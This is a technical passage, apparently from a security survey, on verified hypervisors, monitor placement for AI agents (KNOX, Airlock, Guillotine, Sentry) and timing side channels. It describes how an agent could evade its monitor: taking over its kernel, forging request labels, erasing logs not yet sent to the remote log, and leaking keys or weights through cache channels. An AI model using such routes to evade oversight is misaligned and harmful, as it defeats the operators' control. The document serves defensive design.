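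**CertiKOS** is a kernel from Yale University that can also run virtual machines. Its multicore version, from 2016, has about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code and uses fine-grained locking. Its developers divided the kernel into layers and verified each one separately in the Coq proof assistant.

The bottom layers contain the locks. In a ticket lock, which the Nitro engine also uses, a core takes the next number from a shared counter in one indivisible operation and waits until a second counter reaches that number. The proof of this layer covers every order in which the cores might take their numbers. Proofs about the layer above can then treat "acquire the lock" as a single step and leave out the counters. A queue protected by the lock becomes a single object in the next layer, the scheduler uses the queue, and so on up to the system calls.

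Let $L_1$ be the interface that a module $M$ runs on and $L_2$ the simpler interface that it provides. For every program $P$ that might use the module, the developers prove

$$[\![P \oplus M]\!]_{L_1} \sqsubseteq [\![P]\!]_{L_2}.$$

The program can do nothing with the real module on the lower layer that it couldn't also do on the upper layer, where the module's operations are built in. The result must hold for every valid behaviour of the other cores, so the verifiers can prove a module once and combine it with the rest of the kernel later.

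The multicore CertiKOS theorem covers functional correctness. A separate proof covers information flow, but only for a single-core version. An operator who wants to hide the monitor's secrets from an agent on a different core would therefore need a further proof.

**SeKVM** adapts KVM, a hypervisor already in use inside Linux. KVM is far too large to verify line by line, so researchers at Columbia University split it into two parts in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. A core of a few thousand lines controls the Stage Two tables and the guests' registers. Everything else, including the rest of Linux, runs with fewer privileges and must request access from the core. AWS later divided its own hypervisor in much the same way.

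The SeKVM team proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data even if the rest of KVM does anything its privileges allow. The core uses locks to protect its shared data, and the proof is built in layers, like the one for CertiKOS. Ordinary refinement can hide a leak, as it nearly did for seL4, so the team used layers that preserve information flow. The proof also allows for data that a guest reveals on purpose, such as a network packet.

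That first proof did not allow for weak memory ordering, but the researchers extended their result to Arm's version of it in later work.

SeKVM leaves device drivers in the untrusted part of KVM. It therefore relies on each guest to encrypt the data it sends to disks and networks, and on an IOMMU to keep devices out of protected memory. If an agent's guest writes an unencrypted password to its virtual disk, the theorem does not guarantee that the password stays secret from an attacker who controls the untrusted part.

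The proof of **VeriSMo** (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, a hypervisor that can interrupt VeriSMo at any moment and change the state of the hardware. VeriSMo is a small module rather than a hypervisor. It runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects even from the hypervisor. It starts before the guest's operating system and keeps a higher privilege level than that system. It manages the guest's memory, stores secrets and can stop the guest from adding new code to its kernel.

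Locks can't stop a malicious hypervisor. The proof also can't specify what VeriSMo will read from a page that the hypervisor can write, because the value may change between two reads. VeriSMo therefore divides the proof into two parts.

- A model of the machine includes everything that the hypervisor can do. Each hardware operation has conditions that VeriSMo must meet before using it, and the team proved that if VeriSMo always meets them, no step by anyone breaks confidentiality or integrity.
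- A proof of the Rust code then shows that VeriSMo does meet them, and deals with interference between its own cores. Code needs a permission to touch a piece of memory, and Rust's ownership rules stop two cores from holding the same exclusive permission.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with three lines of code that turn off encryption for a page, write a secret there, and then act on what the page contains. Each line is harmless in the right setting, but together they let the hypervisor read the secret and replace it before the program uses it. VeriSMo requires such a change to the page table to satisfy a condition, so the faulty version would not pass the verifier.

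The proof also covers information flow inside the module by attaching a secrecy label to each value. Neither the public values nor the sequence of memory accesses may depend on a secret. The rule includes memory accesses because an observer who watches a shared cache can sometimes tell which addresses a program used. The team also found a confidentiality requirement that AMD's own module of this kind did not account for.

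| System | Main theorem | Trusted parts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS, multicore version | Functional correctness under any valid interleaving | Processor model, boot loader, assembler | About a tenth of seL4's, according to an seL4 developer |
| SeKVM | Confidentiality and integrity of guests' data | Processor, IOMMU, secure storage, and encryption by the guests | Modest slowdown on applications compared with ordinary KVM |
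| VeriSMo | Functional correctness, information flow, and confidentiality and integrity of the virtual machine | Processor and a cryptographic library with its own proof | Similar to a module written in C |

These speeds have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. VeriSMo also needed a method of restricting interrupts that mainstream Linux lacked at the time, and the team tested VeriSMo with Microsoft's Hyper-V and a modified Linux guest.

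### Can a verified kernel with many locks be fast?

CertiKOS seems to contradict the seL4 team's view that fine-grained locks made their kernel too complex to verify. In March 2020, Obenour asked on the seL4 mailing list why verifying a kernel with such locks was so hard if CertiKOS had managed it. An seL4 developer replied that CertiKOS was "a toy system" with almost no useful functions and about ten times slower than seL4. He added that its multicore version required a lock for every access to shared data, even reads, which was unacceptable for seL4.

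Elphinstone and colleagues found that fine-grained locks slowed seL4's messages far more than a big lock did, even without contention, which supports the objection about locks. Locks around every read would presumably slow them further. The requirement does make a proof easier, because no core can read another's half-finished change.

The factor of ten is weaker evidence because it comes from a competing project and compares two whole kernels, one of which had been tuned for speed for years. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from locking. The proof may account for none of the difference, since a computer checks it before the kernel runs.

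A slow kernel that scales well could still beat a fast one with a big lock on a large enough machine. Suppose a program spends a time $a$ outside the kernel for every call, and a call takes $s$ in the fast kernel and $ks$ in the slow one. Once its lock saturates, the fast kernel completes $1/s$ calls per unit of time, however many cores it has. The slow kernel with perfect scaling completes $n/(a+ks)$ on $n$ cores, so it wins when

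$$n > k + \frac{a}{s}.$$

With 4,000 cycles outside the kernel and 323 inside, $a/s$ is about 12.4. A kernel that is 20% slower needs 14 cores to overtake the saturated big lock, and one that is ten times slower needs 23. On the eight-core server from earlier, the big-lock kernel is faster in both cases. On a 192-core Graviton5, even the kernel that is ten times slower would be the better choice for a workload like this one, if the only alternative were a single lock.

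SeKVM offers the best evidence for the CertiKOS side. Its developers applied related methods to KVM, a hypervisor that people use in practice, and applications slowed down only modestly. But KVM's operations take much longer than seL4's, so the same locks account for a smaller share of the time. The dispute is about whether a kernel can have fine-grained locks, a complete proof and the speed of seL4, and none of these systems has all three.

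### An agent in a verified guest

Suppose an operator rents two virtual machines on a Graviton5 server and puts the agent in one and the monitor in the other. The agent becomes administrator in its own machine and replaces the guest kernel. If the assumptions hold, the operator may conclude that no sequence of verified operations lets the agent read or change the monitor's private memory. This conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's code or on how capable its model is. It also holds if there is a bug in most parts of the Nitro Hypervisor, a guarantee that a conventional hypervisor can't provide.

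That conclusion doesn't cover what the agent sends out over a permitted connection, and the virtual machine in Red Hat's test didn't stop such traffic either. The theorem also allows the agent to delete every file in its own machine, and it doesn't guarantee the monitor a share of processor time. Under VeriSMo's threat model, a hypervisor can likewise refuse to run the machine.

The engine separates EC2 virtual machines from each other, but agent platforms often put many sandboxes into one rented machine to save money. The proof doesn't cover the separation between agents that share a guest kernel, so an operator who wants to rely on the proof would have to rent a separate machine for each agent.

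## Where should the monitor run, and which kernel design suits it?

A proof about a hypervisor protects the monitor only if the hypervisor separates the monitor from the agent. Operators can put a monitor in four main places.

| Place | What must fail before the agent can alter the monitor | What the monitor sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the agent's own kernel | That kernel | Tool calls, system calls and the processes that make them | Very little |
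| In another virtual machine | The hypervisor, or the software that handles the agent's requests | Files and connections that the agent requests | Memory, processor time and slower transfers |
| On other cores with their own memory | The barrier between the memories, or the software that handles requests | The same requests and, with special hardware, the agent's registers and memory | Cores the agent can't use, and perhaps new chips |
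| On another computer | That computer's software, or an administrator's account | Network traffic, and sometimes the agent's memory | Extra hardware and delay |

### Under the agent's own kernel

A monitor next to the agent gets the most detail for the least effort. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built one for regulators who need to test an AI system without seeing its weights. One model, the planner, receives only the user's prompt and lists the tool calls the task should need. A second model, the executor, carries out the task and reads web pages and emails that may contain an attacker's instructions. The monitor compares each call the executor proposes with the planned call at that position and blocks it if the tool or arguments differ.

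In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan, and the checks and signed records added less than 1% to the running time. It could not detect system calls that a compromised tool made from inside its own code. On a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorised system calls, and adding seccomp and Landlock raised this to 100%. The method needs a complete plan in advance, so it would suit coding agents poorly, because they often choose their next command after reading an error message.

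KNOX runs the planner, the executor and the monitor in one confidential virtual machine. That protects them from the hypervisor but not from an attack inside the machine. Duddu and colleagues assume that the attacker can only manipulate the content the executor reads. An agent that took over the guest kernel could rewrite the monitor and sign a false record with the signing key, which is in the same machine.

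Taking over a kernel can be easy once someone has found the right bug. The exploit in Red Hat's test is a 732-byte Python script that works every time. It corrupts the kernel's cached copies of files. OpenShell's supervisor shared that cache with the agent, so a kernel attack could alter the supervisor's program as well as bypass the supervisor.

### Airlock's two confidential virtual machines

A monitor in a second virtual machine has its own kernel, but an ordinary hypervisor can still read and change both machines. If the agent escapes to the host, it reaches the monitor too. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to protect the monitor even after such an escape. It puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another, called the Airlock machine.

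Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The host still allocates memory and decides when each machine runs, but trusted firmware, which Arm calls the Realm Management Monitor, controls the machines' Stage Two tables. Despite its name, this firmware does not watch the agent. When the machines start, the firmware checks a policy that lets the agent's machine share memory only with the Airlock machine. Neither the agent nor the host can change the policy afterwards.

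The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. It has one device for files and one for connections, and the Airlock machine serves both. Suppose the agent wants to call a web service:

1. The broker passes the request to the supervisor, which checks it against the user's policy, as in ordinary OpenShell.
2. A logging service records the connection and sends the record to Azure Confidential Ledger, a remote log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An encrypted web connection waits until the remote log confirms the entry.
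3. The connection opens through the Airlock machine's own network card. The agent has only a fake credential, which the supervisor replaces with the real one.

If the agent takes over its own kernel, it can bypass the broker, but it still has to send its requests to the supervisor. Even if it found another route to the network, it would have no real credentials to use there.

The monitor checks file requests in a similar way, but it relies on the agent's kernel to label each request with the user and process that made it. A compromised kernel can falsify these labels. The policy has looser rules for administrators than for ordinary users, so the kernel could get the looser rules by labeling the agent's requests as an administrator's. Operators therefore need to make the administrator rules strict enough to contain a compromised kernel.

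The log survives more than the policy does.

| What the attacker controls | Policy and credentials | Log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine | Still protected | Intact |
| The agent's machine and the host | Still protected, but the host can stop both machines | Intact, but the host can stop new entries |
| The Airlock machine | Lost | Entries already in the remote log remain; later ones are unreliable |

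In the last case, the attacker can erase a few seconds of records of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests that had not yet reached the remote log. There is no such gap for new encrypted connections. The service writes an entry every ten seconds when nothing happens, so an investigator can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped. Each remote entry holds at most 8 KiB. If a busy period produces more than that and the attacker deletes the local copy, the records that did not fit are lost except for their count.

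The trusted computing base includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, which runs a full Linux kernel. That is far more code than seL4, and it has no machine-checked proof. The argument for Airlock is that the agent can reach very little of this code. The supervisor connects out to the broker and accepts no connections from the agent's machine, so the main targets are the two devices and a small firmware interface.

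No processor with CCA was on sale when the team tested Airlock. They checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates CCA in software. The agent performed 12 tasks six times in each configuration, using a model hosted by OpenAI.

| Average time per task | Everything in one virtual machine | Airlock | Airlock with the remote log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |
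| Local work only | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | Not reported |

Local work took 33% longer, but the user waited only 7% longer because calls to the model took most of the time. Some of the slowdown may come from dividing the board. The single machine had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory, while Airlock gave the agent two processors and 2 GB and kept the rest for the supervisor. The number of steps the agent chose to take also varied between runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret. The team did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

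File access was at most 14% slower in most tests, but throughput fell by 35% when every small write was forced to disk. Encrypting the disk and protecting it against rollback to an old state slowed access much more. On a board without encryption hardware, large reads fell from 112 to 14 MB per second, with or without Airlock.

Airlock records requests from the agent's machine but cannot trace the computations inside it. It also leaves some ways for a hostile agent to pass data to a hostile host. The agent's machine still hands control to the host when it reads certain device settings, and the agent could encode data in those reads or in their timing. Abdollahi and colleagues leave versions for Intel and AMD processors to future work, and expect the AMD version to be harder.

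### Guillotine's separate cores

Airlock's two machines share the server's processor, so they may also share caches. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer in which the monitor and the AI share almost nothing. The design needs processors that no manufacturer makes, and the workshop paper contains no prototype or measurements.

The attacker in Guillotine is the AI model, which may study its sandbox to find a way out. The model's program runs on "model cores", while the hypervisor and the monitor run on "hypervisor cores". Each group has its own memory and caches. No wires connect a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so Guillotine needs no Stage Two tables.

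The hypervisor cores do have wires to the model's side. A hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, then read or change its registers and memory;
- run it one instruction at a time, or make it stop when it reaches a chosen instruction or address;
- prevent it from changing its program or creating new executable code;
- clear its caches and other internal state, where a model might hide messages to itself;
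- switch it off.

A model core cannot operate a disk, a network card or a GPU directly. To use one, it writes a request into a small region of memory shared with the hypervisor and interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request, performs it if it is acceptable and puts the result in the same region. The hardware limits the rate of these interrupts so that the model cannot keep the hypervisor cores busy handling them.

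This gives the monitor a much fuller view than Airlock's supervisor has, but it is less clear whether the monitor could use that view. Mickens and colleagues point out that people cannot directly understand the internals of large models, and they treat the misbehaviour detector, which is part of the trusted computing base, as a black box. The monitor must also pause a core before reading the core's memory, so frequent inspection would slow the model down.

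The ban on new executable code suits a program that only runs a model. A coding agent compiles programs and installs packages, so its tools would have to run somewhere else. The ban also wouldn't stop an interpreter such as Python's from running a new program, because the interpreter reads the program as data.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model sends and receives data under the normal checks |
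| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
| Severed | The model can't send or receive anything, but its cores stay on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and network and power cables are disconnected |
| Decapitation | The cables are also damaged, so people must replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

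Seven administrators control the isolation level from a separate console. Tightening isolation takes three votes, and loosening it takes five. The hypervisor can request a stricter level but can't move to a looser one by itself. A model would have to persuade five administrators to get its restrictions loosened. It would also need five to block a stricter level, since any three of the others could impose it.

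The console and the hypervisor cores regularly exchange signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. An attacker therefore gains little by cutting the console off, but an ordinary fault could also take the system offline.

Core slicing is a more modest way to give the monitor its own cores, but its slices still share the server's memory system, whereas Guillotine would duplicate it. Guillotine's voting rule, regular signals and switch for disconnecting the network cable need no new chips, so an operator could adopt them on today's servers.

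### On another computer

A monitor can also run on a small computer inside the server. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry (unrelated to gVisor's Sentry), which runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a network card with its own processors. In this design, the card sits on the only path between the agent's server and the AI model. Sentry decrypts and checks the traffic between them, and it also reads the memory of the agent's container or microVM.

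NVIDIA claims that its own product, Sentry, remains trustworthy when the host is compromised and can contain an agent within milliseconds. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry requires supported hardware, whereas people can extend OpenShell to other companies' processors.

The network card can stop an agent by cutting its connection to its model, because the agent cannot choose its next action without the model. Programs the agent has already started may keep running. On the example server, however, the model runs on an accelerator in the agent's own partition, so traffic between them would not pass through a network card. Reading memory from outside can also fail, because an agent that controls its kernel may rearrange the data that the monitor expects to find.

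Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's checks to a card like this. Designers would have to protect the memory that the card reads by DMA and make sure the agent had no other way out of the server.

Distance also adds delay. In Airlock, the logging step delayed each new encrypted connection by 259 milliseconds on average, which added about 4 seconds to a task with 15 connections. The remote log's median response time was 213 milliseconds. One run made 236,000 file requests, and it would have taken an extra 14 hours if each request had waited that long in turn. Airlock therefore decides on file requests locally and sends the records to the remote log in batches. A card inside the server would respond much faster than a cloud service, but for most operators a nearby monitor with a distant log is cheaper.

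### A big lock or a static multikernel?

If the monitor runs on the same server as the agent, either in another virtual machine or on other cores, the operator still has to choose the kernel or hypervisor beneath them. The table compares the two multicore designs for seL4.

| | Big lock | Static multikernel |
|---|---|---|
| What must be proved | The lock works; cores change shared data only while they hold it; code outside the lock is safe; the cores cannot deadlock | The kernels' memory regions never overlap; no kernel depends on memory that another core can change |
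| What can be reused | Proofs of the code inside the lock, once verifiers have a concurrent model | Most of the single-core proof, for each kernel |
| Speed | Every system call pays for the lock, and throughput levels off when the lock is always busy | System calls cost about the same as on one core, but calls between programs on different cores need shared memory and interrupts |
| Flexibility | Any core can run any program, and memory can move between programs | Cores and memory stay where the operator put them at boot |
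| Timing influence | One core's system calls can delay another's, and the cores share caches | No core waits for another's kernel, but the cores still share caches |
| Maturity | The kernel is available, but Trustworthy Systems lists its proof as on hold, and an unfinished proof gives no assurance | Kernel support is in development, and the seL4 Foundation schedules the proof for the third quarter of 2028, with partial assurance before then |

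In the earlier example of an overloaded agent and a nearly idle monitor, fixed partitions kept only 6.2 of the server's eight cores busy. A big lock would let the agent use the idle cores, but waiting for the lock would cancel some of the gain. Under the queueing formula from earlier, the big lock gets more work done than fixed partitions only if each core would spend less than about 14% of its time holding the lock.

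A hypervisor would probably stay well below 14%, so the lock's fixed overhead would matter little. If a core spends 5% of its time in the hypervisor and the lock makes that work 50% slower, the core loses about 2.5% of its capacity. The big lock is therefore the better choice for speed when the monitor is quiet and the agent is busy, while the multikernel is better when the monitor keeps its two cores busy.

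Waiting a few microseconds for the lock would not noticeably slow the monitor's decisions. The side channel the lock creates is more of a concern, and it gives an operator who wants to hide the monitor's activity a reason to choose the multikernel, even if that leaves cores idle.

Neither design contains the damage if the agent takes over a kernel, because that kernel could overwrite the monitor's memory. So neither design replaces hardware filters or a log on another computer.

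The static multikernel is better for a server that runs one long-lived agent machine and one monitor, if their memory needs are predictable and the monitor has steady work. It also suits an operator who wants a proof as early as possible. The big lock is better when many sandboxes start and stop, their memory needs change from hour to hour, and the operator is willing to rely on testing.

Von Tessin's clustered multikernel would fit an agent platform better than either. Sandboxes could move freely among the agent's six cores, and an agent that flooded its kernel with system calls would delay only the work on those cores. But his proof has gaps, and the current seL4 project is starting with one core per kernel. An operator who needs a multicore proof before 2028 would have to look outside seL4, for example to the Nitro Isolation Engine, and accept that its proof does not yet cover every part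 of the system.

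## Can leaks through timing and shared caches be closed?

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. Page tables control which addresses a program can read, but they don't reserve cache space for any program. Two programs with completely separate memory therefore still compete for cache space, and each can affect how fast the other runs.

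Suppose the agent and the monitor take turns on one core. The agent reads some of its own data, which the processor copies into the cache. The monitor then finds something suspicious and loads a long list of detection rules, which pushes some of the agent's data out. When the agent reads its data again, some reads take longer because they have to go to main memory. The agent can tell from the delay that the monitor did more work than usual. It may also learn roughly which addresses the monitor used, because data from each address can be stored only in certain places in the cache.

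The cache leaks information in the same way as the shared process counter in the earlier example, but the seL4 confidentiality proof does not cover this leak because its model does not include how long operations take.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) lists other hardware that retains traces of what ran before. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent address translations, branch predictors predict which way a program will go next, and prefetchers load data before a program requests it. Buses and on-chip networks keep no such traces, so they leak only while two programs use them at once, because heavy traffic from one slows the other.

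### Learning a secret or coordinating

Side channels leak information by accident. They matter when programs sharing the agent's hardware hold something valuable, such as another user's password or the key that signs the monitor's log. In a covert channel, the sender cooperates with the receiver. This matters when two agents must not coordinate, or when an agent with confidential data but no network access could pass the data to an agent with network access.

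According to Ge and colleagues, the same mechanism usually carries information orders of magnitude faster as a covert channel than as a side channel, because a cooperating sender can make its signal as clear as possible. They also consider covert channels a threat to programs that would never cooperate with an attacker. In the Spectre attack, for example, the attacker makes fragments of the victim's own code act as the sender.

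If both agents can reach the internet, they can leave messages for each other there, so closing the cache channel does little to stop them from communicating. Ge and colleagues make the same point about public clouds, where they try to prevent only side channels. Covert timing channels become important once an operator has closed the easier routes.

### From bits per slice to seconds

A channel that carries one bit in each 10-millisecond time slice carries 100 bits per second, so it leaks a 256-bit encryption key in 2.56 seconds. If the sender and receiver alternate, so that each bit needs a slice from both, leaking the key takes 5.12 seconds.

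Noise slows the channel, because the sender has to add redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. If the receiver misreads a fraction $e$ of the bits at random, each bit sent carries at most

$$C = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information. With one bit sent every $t$ seconds, a secret of $k$ bits takes at least $kt/C$ seconds.

| Time per bit sent | Bits misread | Information per second | Time for a 256-bit key |
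|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | None | 100 bits | 2.56 s |
| 10 ms | 10% | 53 bits | 4.8 s |
| 10 ms | 25% | 19 bits | 13.6 s |
| 10 ms | 40% | 2.9 bits | 88 s |
| 100 ms | None | 10 bits | 25.6 s |
| 100 ms | 25% | 1.9 bits | 136 s |

The channel closes completely only when the receiver misreads half the bits, which is no better than guessing. Adding noise or switching less often therefore only delays the loss of a key. But slowing a channel protects large secrets. At 100 bits per second, a gigabyte of model weights would take about two and a half years to leak.

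Another idea is to stop programs from measuring time. Ge and colleagues consider this infeasible except in extremely constrained settings. A coding agent needs clocks for ordinary work such as running tests with time limits.

### Time protection, step by step

Time protection is a set of operating-system measures that stop one program from affecting the timing that another observes. Ge and colleagues built it into seL4. Their design clears whatever two partitions use in turn, divides whatever they could use at the same time, and hides how long the clearing takes.

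Each core has its own TLB, branch predictors and small caches. The kernel flushes (resets) them at each switch between partitions so that nothing from the old partition remains. Flushing the large caches would take much longer and would not help when programs on different cores use the same cache at the same time.

The kernel instead divides the large caches by page colouring. A page's physical address determines which section of the cache can hold its contents, and that section is the page's colour. If the agent's pages and the monitor's pages have different colours, neither can push the other's data out. A cache of size $S$ that can hold $w$ blocks of data in each of its sets, on a machine with pages of size $P$, has

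$$\frac{S}{wP}$$

colours. The Intel processor in the tests had a 256 KiB level 2 cache with $w = 8$ and 4 KiB pages, which gives 8 colours. Its 32 KiB level 1 data cache, also with $w = 8$, has only one colour, so the kernel has to flush it.

Colouring makes an agent platform use more memory, because partitions can't share ordinary pages, even for identical copies of a library. The number of colours also limits the number of partitions. The same Intel processor had 32 colours in its last-level cache, the largest cache, which all its cores share. A host with hundreds of sandboxes could not give each one its own colour.

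The kernel's own code and data are also in the cache. To test whether this leaks information, Ge and colleagues ran two programs with different cache colours on the same kernel. The sender made one of three system calls or none, and the receiver timed its own access to the part of the cache that the kernel used. The receiver gained 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, which is enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 0.65 seconds.

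To remedy this, they give each partition its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory of that partition's colours. The first program to run divides the free memory by colour and makes the copies. This resembles a multikernel, except that several kernels can take turns on one core. Making a copy took 79 microseconds on the Intel machine, less than a third of the time Linux needed to start a process, so an operator can add partitions while the system runs. The copies still share about 9.5 KiB of data per core, including the scheduler's queues. On several cores, they also share the big lock, which has a side channel.

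Flushing the cache can itself leak information, because it takes longer when the old partition has changed more of the cached data. The kernel therefore pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time after the timer interrupt before starting the next program. This fixed time has to be long enough for the slowest possible switch.

A switch from the agent to the monitor on the same core works like this:

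1. The timer interrupts the agent. The kernel takes the lock and chooses the next thread.
2. The kernel blocks the agent's device interrupts, then changes to the monitor's kernel stack and page tables. This also selects the monitor's copy of the kernel.
3. It releases the lock and enables the monitor's interrupts.
4. It flushes the state held within the core.
5. It reads all the data that the kernel copies share, so that later access to the data takes the same time whatever the agent did.
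6. It waits until the fixed time.
7. It restarts the timer and runs the monitor.

Step 2 prevents a program from setting a device timer to go off during another program's turn. Without this step, Ge and colleagues measured a channel of 0.9 bits per time slice.

### Measured leakage and overhead

Ge and colleagues built a sender and a receiver for each kind of shared hardware and estimated how much information each observation carried about the sender's input. Random noise can look like a small leak, so they also paired the observations with randomly chosen inputs 100 times and checked whether the real estimate was larger than chance would produce. The table gives some of their results in thousandths of a bit per observation.

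| Shared part | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 30.2 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 600 | 1.9 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kernel code and data | 790 | 0.6 | 20 | 0 |

With protection on, only Intel's level 2 cache showed a definite leak. The other results were either within the range of noise or too small for the test to resolve. The cache leaked 50.5 thousandths of a bit per observation, which at one observation every 10 milliseconds would reveal a 256-bit key in about 51 seconds. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths, so the same key would take nearly seven minutes to reveal. Ge and colleagues suspected that the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which they could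 not turn off.

They also tested a known side-channel attack between two cores, in which one program recovers a decryption key by observing another's use of the last-level cache. After colouring, the attacker could no longer detect any activity.

Padding appeared to close a channel of 1.4 bits per observation on the Arm board. In one of the two measurements, though, noise alone could produce an apparent leak of over 0.2 bits, so a smaller real leak might have gone unnoticed. Such tests also cover only the senders and receivers that the testers thought to build.

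Before padding, a protected switch took about 30 microseconds on either machine. With 10-millisecond slices, that is roughly 0.3% of the time, compared with 3 to 4% for flushing every cache. Losing cache space slows programs more. With half the colours and padded switches, a set of older scientific programs ran on average 3.4% slower on Intel (11% at worst) and 1.1% slower on Arm (7% at worst). These slowdowns are modest, but both processors were already old in 2019, and the programs were not AI workloads.

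### A contract with the hardware

An instruction set specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. Manufacturers can therefore add a predictor or change a cache without telling the kernel's developers how to clear it. Ge and colleagues want a stricter contract between hardware and software, under which the operating system can flush or divide every shared resource and can divide any that programs use at the same time.

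The processors they tested did not meet these conditions. The Intel processors had no instruction for flushing only the level 1 caches, so the team replaced the old contents by loading other data and running through a long series of jumps. This method depends on how the processor chooses which cache contents to replace, which Intel does not document.

A proof needs the contract even more than a test does. Suppose the time $t$ that the monitor takes for its next operation is some function

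$$t = f(m, q, h, s)$$

of its own memory and registers $m$, its share of the large caches $q$, the state held within the core $h$, and the starting time $s$. The verifiers don't have to know $f$, which would require a complete description of the processor. They have to show only that the agent's actions cannot change any of the four inputs. Memory protection takes care of $m$, colouring of $q$, flushing of $h$ and padding of $s$. But the kernel's code cannot show that a flush instruction really clears all of $h$. If the processor has a predictor that the instruction leaves alone, $f$ has another input and the argument fails. The verifiers have to assume that the manufacturer has kept the contract, or someone has to verify the processor.

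### The proof for seL4

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray proposed a proof of this kind, based on a highly abstract model of the shared hardware. In *Towards provable timing-channel prevention* (2020), they outlined how the proof might work on hardware that satisfied the contract. They were also working to add the missing features to RISC-V, an open instruction set.

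Some of that hardware now exists. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes Cheshire, a RISC-V platform that Sison's group at UNSW Sydney has worked on with ETH Zürich. Its fence.t instruction flushes all the state within a core and waits until a set time. The last-level cache can have partitions of different sizes, and the kernel can flush each one separately. Sison reports that such features made a proof feasible where software substitutes did not. For example, software can try to clear a cache by loading other data into it, but proving that this works would require an exact model of how the cache replaces its contents.

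The seL4 proof itself has been slower. Sison and colleagues published a formal definition of time protection in 2023. In 2024 they planned three steps towards proving total isolation: prove time protection for seL4's abstract specification, extend the refinement proofs to preserve it, and then prove it for the C code.

Their original method added a record of every address the kernel touched, so that they could prove the kernel touched only addresses allowed for the current partition. But the existing proofs often rely on an operation changing nothing, and updating the record counts as a change. In the September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 places where proofs still failed after the team had repaired others. The C code also touches addresses that do not appear in the abstract specification, which would have caused more failures.

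The team now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and aims to prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside this set. In September, the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress. seL4 therefore has a formal definition of time protection, but only a partial proof that it prevents timing leaks.

Timing also weakens an earlier example, in which a monitor in one partition reads a page of the agent's memory without revealing anything. The monitor's reads can push parts of that page out of the agent's section of the cache. When the agent next uses the page, it can tell from the delay that the monitor has read it.

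Sison describes several remedies that Varun Sethu, a UNSW student, tested in 2025. Copying the data between separate pages during the switch closed the channel but added roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. Reserving cache colours for shared pages wastes space, and typical Arm boards have only 16 colours. Clearing the cache by loading other data still left a leak. The group is now trying Cheshire's divisible cache. A proof for one-way communication would come after the proof of total isolation.

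### Proving that a processor isolates timing

In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) designed a two-core RISC-V processor and gave a machine-checked proof that enclaves running on it do not affect each other's timing. An enclave here is a program with exclusive use of a core and some memory while it runs. Lau and colleagues believe their proof is the first of its kind for an enclave system.

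Their specification describes a separate computer for each enclave, connected to the outside world only through permitted input and output. Let $M$ be the real processor, $\Pi$ a set of such separate computers, and $\omega$ any possible behaviour of the outside world. The processor is secure if

$$\exists\,\Pi\;\;\forall\,\omega:\quad (M,\omega) \equiv (\Pi,\omega),$$

where $\equiv$ means that both sides produce the same outputs at every clock cycle.

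Suppose two enclaves request memory in the same cycle and one has to wait. Two separate computers could not in general reproduce that delay, because neither has any information about the other's requests, so the design would fail. Lau and colleagues' processor avoids the problem by giving the cores alternate turns at the memory port, whether or not they need them. This closes a channel that Ge and colleagues could not close on ordinary hardware, but a core sometimes has to wait while the port is idle.

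The specification models a core's switch between enclaves as replacing the old computer with a new one. Only the old enclave's memory and registers survive, because the specification lists them explicitly. The processor must therefore clear everything else that could affect the next enclave. As with noninterference, nobody has to list the possible leaks in advance.

The specification is 280 lines long and the proof about 13,000, or nearly 18,000 with level 1 caches. Most of the proof does not depend on whether the processor computes correct results, so the team could improve the branch predictor in about a day without changing the specification or the main proof. Adding the caches took three to four weeks.

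The result has limits that matter for agents:

- The time needed to clear a core can depend on what the old enclave did, and the specification allows this leak. Padding would remove it, but Lau and colleagues warn that the cost might be unacceptable.
- An enclave gives up its core voluntarily, so a hostile one could keep it forever. The team describes how to add a time limit but did not include one.
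- The proof excludes physical channels such as power consumption.
- The design is much simpler than a server processor, and the team ran its programs in simulation.

The proof also relies on the Z3 solver and an unverified translation between two versions of the hardware language. Lau and colleagues leave proofs about the software to other work. A complete argument for a sandbox would need both a processor proof like theirs and a kernel proof like the one under way for seL4.

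### Buses, interconnects and dedicated cores

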